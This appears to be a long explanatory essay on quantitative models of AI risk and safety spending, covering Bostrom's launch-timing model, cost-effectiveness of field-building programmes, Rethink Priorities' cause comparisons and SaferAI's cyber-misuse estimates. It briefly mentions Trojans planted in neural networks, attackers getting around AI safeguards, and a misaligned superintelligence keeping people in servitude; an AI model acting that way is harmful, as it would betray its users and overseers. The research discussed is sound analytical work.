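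where k is the rate of safety progress, compounded continuously. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 10.5% and the launch point is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would cost about 2 points as well.

The waiting times below come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch points come from the formula.

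| Yearly fall in risk | Launch point | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the best choice is to launch immediately and accept an even chance that everyone dies. Waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 1.25% of people would die in that time who would have survived an immediate launch.

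The best wait in that case depends heavily on other assumptions. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, it falls back to zero. Allowing for the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth makes it 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the same changes move the best wait only between 6.7 and 11.3 years.

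The extra years of life matter more. If success raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the formula would give a launch point of 6% when risk falls by 10% a year. The wait from a starting risk of 20% would then rise from 8 months to nearly 11 years. Raising life expectancy far beyond 1,400 years would hardly change the answer, because the death rate after launch is already close to zero.

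The best launch date also differs from person to person. At the same rate of safety progress, somebody with 10 years left to live should want to launch when the risk is 48%, while somebody with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives them extra weight would bring the date forward.

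### A pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one version of his model, AGI is available from the start. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

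Bostrom assumed that progress slows down at exactly these dates. The length of the pause therefore comes almost directly from his schedule, which he has no measurements to support. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk roughly in half, so a society that started at 50% would launch at 26%.

When the decision-maker can also bring AGI forward, doing so is often best because the period of fast safety progress then starts sooner. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is based on this result. The only downside of hurrying in this calculation is losing the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. If a rushed project were also more likely to produce a dangerous design, or if competitors made a pause at the end impossible, hurrying would be worse than it is in the model.

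Bostrom also added safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In the schedule above, with the initial risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The benefit disappears if the people in charge ignore a failed test.

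### Counting future people

Jones and Bostrom reach their main results without giving much weight to people who will live centuries from now. Giving those people more weight raises the best level of spending in Jones's simulations to 29.5% of output, but whether it raises or lowers the acceptable risk depends on whether AI brings medical progress. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

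Jones gets 91% because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean faster population growth forever. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. In both cases, he assumes that lifespans would never increase without AI. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate after a century, the 91% would fall to about 39%. A society that cares about the distant future has more reason than others to wait for such medical progress.

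To answer Bostrom's question, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can replace the yearly death rate with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already compared waiting for safer AI with the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, an invented figure, and research lowers AI risk by 10% a year. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then 29 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is below 1%.

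In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to using such calculations for government policy, because counting all future people implies that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk, which democratic governments cannot ask of voters. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, and Jones's results support this conclusion when he leaves out future generations.

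Bostrom's decision to leave out future people drew most of the criticism in the forum discussion. Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years omits. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later date and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He had set aside the wish for humanity to continue, leaving it to a separate analysis that he might never write.

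Oliver Habryka argued that the moral assumption determines the answer. If only living people count and only AI can greatly extend their lives, he said, they should obviously gamble, and every earlier generation should have gambled on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve current citizens than all possible future people, and that working out what each moral view implies is useful. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations but thought this was very different from being indifferent to extinction.

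Another reader's calculation suggests the difference is large. The reader reprogrammed the basic model, found that one published wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4, and asked how long people would wait if they would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Even people who care mostly about themselves might accept that exchange.

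Kulveit also predicted that people would cite the paper as support for speeding up AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström did read it as an argument for acceleration, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom had written that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He listed many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving development to military projects or less careful countries, but his equations include only one of them, the longer exposure to other dangers while people wait.

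The equations also include no outcome worse than death. One reader pointed out that a badly controlled superintelligence might leave people alive in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 65%.

### What safety work achieves

Jones and Bostrom both assume how effective safety work is rather than deriving it from evidence. Jones assumes that money lowers the risk by a certain share, and Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a certain percentage each year. The starting risk is no better supported. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, describes Jones's inputs on the danger of extinction as "estimates, or guesstimates".

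The two kinds of effectiveness are connected because research spending could make each year of waiting reduce risk by more. If extra funding raised the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 50%, Bostrom's launch point would drop from 19% to 3.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would shorten from 9.4 years to 3.9. A model with a fixed rate of progress omits both benefits when it is used to estimate a grant's value.

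Suppose instead that a grant pays for a new technique that cuts the starting risk once, from 50% to 40%, and that research then lowers it by 10% a year, as before. A decision-maker who follows Bostrom's rule still launches when the risk reaches 19%, but does so about two years earlier. Living people benefit because fewer of them die while waiting, but the chance that humanity survives the launch is unchanged. Binder similarly warned that selfish actors should be willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A funder who wants the technique to reduce that risk also needs a way to stop developers from using up the gain by launching sooner.

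## Cost-effectiveness estimates for field-building and for comparing causes

Estimating how much safety research a funder gets for its money is a more modest task than estimating how far safety work lowers risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) does this for a prize competition, a workshop and a social event that the nonprofit used to interest machine-learning researchers in safety. It compares them with paying somebody to do safety research.

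### Quality-adjusted research years

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 50 weeks of 40 hours by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community, who is at peak productivity, does all the work now and stays in AI. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Any other year of research counts for more or less than one. Over a career, a participant produces

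QARYs = S × A × ∫ (time on research × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. S is how many hours of a scientist's work one hour of this person's work is worth, and A is the person's ability relative to the average. Relevance is how many hours of work on adversarial robustness one hour on this person's topic is worth. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

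In the center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 average scientists who would otherwise spend 60 years on topics irrelevant to safety. It gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. That comes to 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per scientist, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

### The prize competition, step by step

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) offered $50,000 in prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for detecting and analysing Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network. The center's estimate starts with a budget of $65,000, of which $12,000 is fixed. The rest pays for the prizes and for work that grows with the number of entries, such as judging.

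More entrants mean a smaller expected prize for each, which in turn attracts fewer entrants. The center solved for the number of entrants at which these effects balance, about 200 people with an expected prize of roughly $300 each. It then replaced the simple example's assumptions one group at a time.

| What the calculation includes | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of entrants | 120 | 1,800 |
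| Entrants' jobs | 45 | 690 |
| Relevance of their research | 360 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, departures from AI and discounting | 26 | 390 |

The total falls in the second row because many entrants were engineers, and the center counts an engineer's hour as a tenth of a scientist's. It counts a professor's hour as ten scientist hours. A PhD student's hour also counts as a tenth of a scientist's, but this rises to about two thirds after graduation, when some students become scientists or professors.

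For the third row, the center gave Trojan research a relevance of 10. It guessed that the scientists, professors and students who entered already spent half their research time on Trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average relevance of 5.05. After the competition, 2% of their research moves to Trojans and the average rises to 5.15. That figure is right if 2% of the less relevant half moves. If 2% of all their research moved, the average would be 5.25 and the lasting gain would be twice as large. The competition therefore makes existing researchers slightly more likely to work on Trojans but doesn't change anyone's chance of a research career.

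Most of the drop in the last row comes from discounting. The center values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, so 60 years of steady work count as about four and a half years of work done now. The center's reasoning is that a new research topic often grows exponentially and its first few researchers have an outsized influence on it. For example, the center thinks that if work on understanding the insides of neural networks had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. The center acknowledges that its view is not a consensus, and somebody who thinks the best safety research has to wait for more advanced AI would use a much lower discount rate.

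### Why the conference social came first

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for more relevant research (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Workshop with smaller awards (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A scientist's work on Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
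| A PhD student's work on Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The cost per participant has the largest effect on the gap between the events and direct funding. It is about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $500,000 for the scientist. The center generously assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and would otherwise do irrelevant work. A year of the scientist's work is worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs before the final adjustments. But the benefit stops when the funding does, whereas people who attended an event do slightly more relevant research for the rest of their careers.

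The social's score can be roughly reconstructed from the center's figures. The center counted about 300 attendees, a rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes. The average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists, because many are professors, and the relevance of their research rises by about 0.05. Over four and a half discounted years, that comes to 0.05 × 2.2 × 4.5, or about half a QARY per attendee.

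Half a research year is a large effect to attribute to such an event, and a reader who went through the published code found it surprising. Nobody had measured whether attendees changed what they worked on. The Center for AI Safety asked people who had run these programmes what participants studied before and after, then adjusted the answers for consistency. Its staff call this "not a robust method" for such an important number and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. The social would still match the scientist if its effect on relevance were 170 times smaller than assumed, but a conference social could easily have no lasting effect, which would make its score zero.

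The relevance figures are no more certain. The hypothetical prize is for research on making AI systems averse to power. The center considers this research ten times as relevant as Trojan research, which alone makes the prize's benefit about ten times larger. Switching from one plausible opinion about relevance to another could change a programme's estimated impact more than a thousandfold. The center describes most of its assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

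A funder with a large budget also can't fund many socials. The center tested a scenario in which staff work about 78% more hours on a programme and earn 33% more. If the social's fixed cost of $2,700 is all staff time, it would rise to about $6,400, more than the event's whole budget. Because the social's cost could rise this much and the workshop can use much more money, the center did not conclude that funders should drop the lower-ranked programmes.

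The discount rate hardly affects the ranking of the three events, since they all affect research straight away. It matters much more for the four student programmes, whose ranking changes with the rate. The center's default estimates for these programmes ranged from 4.7 to 340 QARYs per million dollars. With a 20% discount rate, a student who will start research in eight years has to do six years of research to match one year done today. For somebody who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, about a quarter of a year would be enough.

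One commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the companion report, could not find the assumed tenfold advantage in ability in the code, where every ability value was 1. The scientist's 84 QARYs seem to include it, because one year at average ability and a relevance of 10 cannot produce more than 10 QARYs. Without the advantage, the estimate for funding the scientist directly would fall to about 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the events would look even better by comparison.

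### From research to risk

A QARY measures research produced, and the center did not estimate how much a QARY lowers the risk of catastrophe. It preferred the unit partly because people can gather evidence about how many researchers a programme reaches and what they study. An estimate of risk reduction would have needed strong assumptions about what the research achieves.

A funder can therefore use QARYs to compare two ways of producing research, but not to compare research with other work, such as that of politicians and lobbyists, which QARYs don't count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign for safety rules removes 0.001 points of risk per million dollars. The workshop produces 3,300 QARYs for the same money, so it is better than the campaign only if each QARY removes more than about 0.0000003 points. That depends on all the factors in the earlier models, including alignment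 difficulty, timelines and whether developers use what researchers find. The value of a QARY would also change as research accumulates, as in Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve.

The relevance values in the center's report are never negative, so a programme that pushes people towards more dangerous research scores no worse than one with no effect.

### A project that can fail or backfire

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, included the possibility of harm in its 2023 Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model. The model compares projects on existential risk with projects on global health and animal welfare. It scores each project by how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) the project prevents, or the equivalent in other benefits, per $1,000. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or illness.

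One of the ready-made examples is a huge project on AI misalignment, with a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion. By default, it has a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. A bad effect raises the risk of extinction by 30% as much as a good effect would lower it. The project therefore has a 1.9% chance of success and a 0.8% chance of backfiring, so its average effect is 0.019 − 0.008 × 0.3, or about 1.65% of a full success. The average would fall by a third if backfiring did as much harm as success does good, and to zero if it did about 2.3 times as much.

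Rethink Priorities runs 150,000 simulations, randomly determining in each one whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens. In most of them the project makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. Apart from random error, the average is the same as multiplying the value of a success by 1.65%, but the user also sees how likely the project is to achieve nothing.

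In the default results that one user recorded, the AI project had no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations. Its average was still 154 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 21 for a charity that just meets the standard of GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities, and 719 for campaigns to improve the lives of chickens.

These defaults are a poor basis for choosing a cause. In the forum discussion of *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a commenter noticed that a project on natural disasters scored about as well as the ones on AI, although the chance that a natural disaster kills everyone is tiny. One of the developers replied that much of the project's value came from preventing disasters that kill many people without causing extinction. The developer also advised users to put "very little trust" in the default values. The team had wanted the defaults to reflect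 the best evidence and expert opinion but could not agree on the values.

### How long the future lasts

The default results count only the next thousand years, with a population limited by what the Earth can support. If a user extends the period, Rethink Priorities assumes that people settle other star systems at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that expands for ten times as long fills a thousand times as much space. The value of preventing extinction then depends mostly on how fast people expand and how long they last, and much less on how good each life is. Nobody has good evidence about how fast people would expand or how long they would last.

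If the future is long, existential risk projects have a much higher expected value than the others, but the software has trouble calculating it. With 150,000 simulations, a project's average value switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of simulations. Suppose that one simulation in a million contains nearly all the value. A run of 150,000 has only a 14% chance of including it. If another one in a million contains an equally large loss, the sign of the average depends on which of them the run includes.

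The draws are also independent, as they were in the Monte Carlo version of Carlsmith's argument, and here a correlation could reverse the conclusion. If projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where people could have settled space quickly, the harm would fall mainly on the largest possible futures and the benefit on smaller ones. Rethink Priorities notes that this could make the expected value of work on existential risk "massively negative". It had no particular reason to expect such a correlation, but few people had looked for one.

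### Donors who dislike long shots

A donor might have to choose between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average (12 rather than 9.9), yet many people would choose the first. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, examines what such preferences imply for comparing causes. It considers existential risk projects in general, including a risky type that is less likely to work and more likely to backfire, and a conservative type with smaller expected effects.

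Duffy separates three attitudes among donors. Some dislike spending money that makes no difference or does harm, some dislike acting when nobody knows the probabilities, and some care most about preventing the worst states of the world. The table gives scores in powers of ten. A 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and a −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

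| Project, and how long its effects last | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to unknown odds | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
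| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row goes from best to worst in two of the columns. The second column assumes moderate risk aversion. A donor with this level of aversion would give up saving ten people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 was at least 5%, whereas a donor who maximised expected value would need 1%. Duffy based this level on her own intuition and a Twitter poll.

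One common way to represent a risk-averse donor is to start from the worst outcome and multiply each further improvement by p^1.54, where p is the chance of doing at least that well, so a 5% chance counts as 1%. Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of saving a million people and a 0.03% chance of killing a million. Its expected value is 1,000 − 300 = 700 lives saved. For the risk-averse donor, the chance of success counts for only 24 lives and the chance of harm for 461, so the project looks like a loss of 437 lives. Long shots that can backfire do so badly because this weighting shrinks small chances of success, here about fortyfold, and increases small chances of harm by about half.

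The second and third columns also use different definitions of making a difference. In the second, a project has value only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, while in the third, lowering the probability of a catastrophe is valuable in itself. This change is enough to move the longer-lasting conservative project from −3 to 4.

Under the stricter standard, a thousand AI safety donors who could each fund an independent project with a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe might all refuse, because each donor's money would almost certainly achieve nothing. Yet if they all funded their projects, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. Duffy also notes that a project might be necessary for an effort to succeed without being sufficient, but leaves this related problem to future research. The aversion to doing harm is easier to defend, because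 adding more donors doesn't make a project less likely to backfire.

These results also depend on the inputs, many of which Duffy describes as guesses. Duffy leaves out diminishing returns, so the scores apply only to small donations. The comparison with hens also requires a number for how much a hen's suffering matters relative to a person's.

### Risk in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised calculations of the value of reducing existential risk for neglecting the risk that continues in later centuries. Humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next, so the value of surviving depends on how long humanity can expect to last afterwards. The notes to *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, a podcast episode with Thorstad, list his papers *High risk, low reward* and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

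Suppose that every century of survival is equally valuable and that the risk of extinction is 20% in each one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/0.2, or five, centuries, counting this one. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk in every century were 1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 0.001 × 100, also a tenth of a century. The results match because a higher risk in every century increases the risk removed by a proportional cut but shortens the expected future by the same factor.

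The value becomes enormous only if the danger later falls:

| Risk in each later century | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 200 centuries |

People who expect such a fall call the present a "time of perils". They argue that AI and other new technologies make this period unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer if it survives. Rethink Priorities' model can represent either view, because users enter a yearly risk for each future period, and the risks they enter decide the result.

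One commenter on *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* said its default settings greatly undervalued the future, because surviving the time of perils could be worth the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives. Another replied that a population of today's size lives about 10^10 lives per century, so reaching 10^70 would take 10^60 centuries and require a risk of catastrophe per century of about 10^−60. A larger population would reach that total sooner, but it would still have to avoid catastrophe for a very long time.

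The first commenter answered that the risk might fall to practically zero, and that the futures where this happens hold most of the value even if they are unlikely. The table supports the second claim. If there is a 1% chance that later risk falls to 0.01% and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, the project is worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries, which is 21 times its value if the risk never falls.

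That answer assumes that the probability of a future shrinks more slowly than its value grows. The sceptical commenter gave a counterexample, a distribution where a future worth around 10^70 lives is so much less likely than one worth around 10^50 that the larger future adds no more to the total than the smaller one. Nobody has evidence favouring this distribution over a more generous one, so when a comparison between causes depends on the choice, its result comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

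The length of the future matters much less for a choice between two AI safety projects. If both reduce this century's risk, a longer future multiplies their value by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. It changes the comparison with global health more, though perhaps by less than the huge numbers would imply, because, as the sceptic pointed out, saving lives or speeding up economic growth could also raise or lower the risk of extinction. A donor who counts the far future for AI safety should then count it for health and growth projects too, but the 2023 model does not.

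Later risk can still change the ranking of AI projects if one of them has a lasting effect. In the example with a constant 20% risk, cutting the risk to 18% in every century is worth 0.56 centuries, more than five times as much as cutting it in this century alone. A government institution that keeps reducing risk, or a safe AI system that helps prevent later disasters, might have such a lasting effect. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project affects the risk for only a few decades, which would undervalue projects like these.

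### Splitting money between worldviews

Rethink Priorities has since built a second model, which recommends how to divide a donor's money instead of producing a list of scores. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* introduced a fund based on this model in May 2026. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a user defines several worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and beliefs about the future, and gives each a probability. The software then scores every charitable fund under each worldview, uses six methods of compromise to turn the scores into allocations, and averages the allocations.

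Several of the inputs address problems with the 2023 model. A worldview can give full weight to effects in the first century, for example, and none to those after 500 years. It can also raise or lower a fund's score to account for the effects of transformative AI. A malaria charity might achieve less if AI soon produced a cheap cure, or more if AI helped it deliver treatment. The software allocates money $2 million at a time and lowers each fund's score as it receives more, so the best fund doesn't automatically get all the money.

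One setting would especially reduce the estimated value of projects like the 2023 example on AI misalignment. It gives full weight to a fund's results except in the top 2.5% of simulations, where more extreme results get less weight. Fewer than 0.4% of simulations in the 2023 example showed any effect, so a rule of this kind would reduce the weight given to all of the benefit. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement and that a different one would have changed the results.

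The allocation also depends on how the user divides the total risk of extinction among AI, biological threats and nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in these shares can move significant amounts of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk is 5% and a grant removes a thousandth of the AI risk. The grant removes 0.003 percentage points of risk if AI's share is 60%, but only 0.002 if it is 40%. In the second case, a grant that costs the same and removes 0.0025 percentage points of biological risk is the better choice.

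## SaferAI's and EleutherAI's risk models

Users of Rethink Priorities' model have to decide how much extinction risk comes from AI, which they can't determine by measurement. Two groups have tried to base risk models more on measurements. In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, published a risk-modelling method that starts from AI systems' scores on standard tests. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI used observed rates of AI misbehaviour to model whether AI systems that help build their successors will stay cooperative.

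### From a test score to yearly damage

AI companies test their systems for dangerous abilities, and in their safety policies they typically promise extra safeguards once a system crosses some threshold. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would misuse the system, against whom, and how much harm they would do. A company that measures only abilities also can't tell how much risk its safeguards remove. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to model the risk itself, have independent experts audit the result, and compare it with a limit set in advance. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

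Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to produce the estimate. For misuse by criminals or hostile states, they calculate

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modeller first chooses a scenario and estimates these factors for a world where attackers make no real use of AI. Experts then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given test score, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their answers.

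In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They measured harm in dollars, so the results are not direct estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. They favoured attacks that were already common and that they expected AI to make easier or more frequent. The nine scenarios therefore do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, and they leave out any entirely new type of attack that AI might make possible.

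### The ransomware estimate

Murray and colleagues give the most detail on one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people lock a small company's data, steal a copy and demand a ransom. These are their estimates without AI:

| Factor | Best guess | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | |
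| Ransom per success, counting victims who refuse to pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the best guesses gives about $102 million a year. Varying only the number of groups from 1 to 40 moves the total from about $10 million to $410 million.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts indirectly, because criminals do not publish their failures. A group of ten could manage about 150 a year, known successes implied 350, and a group would need 400 to earn a steady income. They chose 200, giving most weight to the first figure. But the second and third figures assume that 10% of attempts succeed. At their final success rate of 6.4%, those figures would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the published range.

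They also compared their figures with data on actual ransoms. The estimates imply that each group member brings in about $210,000 a year. If each of the roughly 3,000 people they believe to be in the business brought in that much, victims would pay about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that one firm reported for 2024. This is some evidence that the estimates of attempts, success rate and ransom are about right in combination. The comparison doesn't test the number of groups in the scenario, which has the widest range of any factor, because that number cancels out of the calculation.

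### Adding AI

Murray and colleagues chose two tests from more than twenty to represent AI's abilities. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine attackers whose AI could do a particular task and all the easier ones. Each factor depends on only one of the two tests. Some factors are poorly matched to their test, and Murray and colleagues say that neither test is likely to have much bearing on the size of a ransom.

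They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence for each of the 50 combinations of factor and task, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. One expert's figure was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that estimate.

The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. They also tried this on the ransomware scenario, where the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. When all the factors were multiplied, the human experts' estimate of AI's effect could be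 more than ten times the model's.

The simulation takes all its factors from one expert at a time. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore stays pessimistic throughout a run, whereas Bates's synthetic estimates mixed answers from different people. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave these results:

| AI that attackers can use | Most likely yearly damage | 5–95% range |
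|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| A system that can do even the hardest tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

AI could still have an effect even though the first figure is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, because the two figures measure different things. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, well below its mean. The 5% of results above $1.75 billion alone add at least $87 million to the mean. Murray and colleagues compare means, and by that measure the AI of late 2025 raised the damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

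In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the mean fell. The language model's written reasons suggested that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues also blame its narrow ranges. For factors without a natural upper limit, they use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 2, a most likely value of 10, a highest value of 78 and a mean of 20. The estimate with AI has a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 11, a highest value of 18 and a mean of about 11.2. The most likely value is 10% higher with AI, but the mean is 44% lower, only because the second range is narrower.

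A test score also stops being informative once a system can do every task, because a better system then gets the same score and the same estimate of damage. In late 2025, the best systems solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." SaferAI can switch to harder tests, but the experts then have to estimate every factor again.

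### Entering a safeguard

Murray and colleagues do not compare safeguards. They assume attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, because people could still get around the protections on leading systems. They suggest that a later version of their risk model could also multiply by the probability that an attacker gets this access.

That number should multiply only the damage that AI adds, since criminals would still attack without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly damage is $100 million without AI and $160 million with it. A safeguard that keeps half of the attackers from using AI halves the added $60 million, saving $30 million. A programme that helps victims recover faster and cuts the damage per attack by a fifth saves $32 million of the full $160 million, so it is slightly better if the two cost the same. If the safeguard kept 60% of attackers from using AI, it would save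 $36 million and be the better choice. But if attackers could switch to another company's AI, the safeguard would save almost nothing, while the recovery programme would still save $32 million.

Murray and colleagues calculate how much each factor contributes to AI's effect. The largest contributor varied by scenario but was never the number of attempts per attacker. They hope that results like these will help defenders set priorities. However, as in Carlsmith's product, halving any factor halves the total, regardless of which factor AI raised most. Defenders would also need to know the cost of lowering each factor, which the model doesn't include.

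They warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and consider comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful. But those comparisons also come mostly from the language model, whose answers sometimes implied that attackers with a more capable AI would do less damage.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

When SaferAI presented the method on a forum, one reader doubted that it was better than asking experts directly how much damage they expected. The experts could see a full description of the AI system, which would tell them more than two test scores would. They could also allow for reactions that the multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks became more profitable, or companies spending more on defence if losses grew.

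For example, if AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds and nothing else changes, the damage doubles. If the higher profits also double the number of attackers, the damage quadruples. If companies improve their defences enough to return the success rate to its original level, the damage doesn't rise. Experts could include some of these effects when they estimate the number of attackers, but SaferAI's models hold defences fixed.

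A member of the SaferAI team replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on, and cited a textbook on expert judgement that draws on three older studies in which detailed questions worked better. Experts answering a broad question might each imagine a different scenario without realising it. The team also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which a single total would not show. But the team member conceded that combining the answers might introduce errors that outweigh the benefit of narrow questions. SaferAI could model the links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate those links too.

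The reader thought that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. A modeller who asks only about the factors misses that disagreement and combines them with a formula the experts never chose. The MTAIR team had faced a similar problem when it found that researchers disagreed about which variables belonged in its map.

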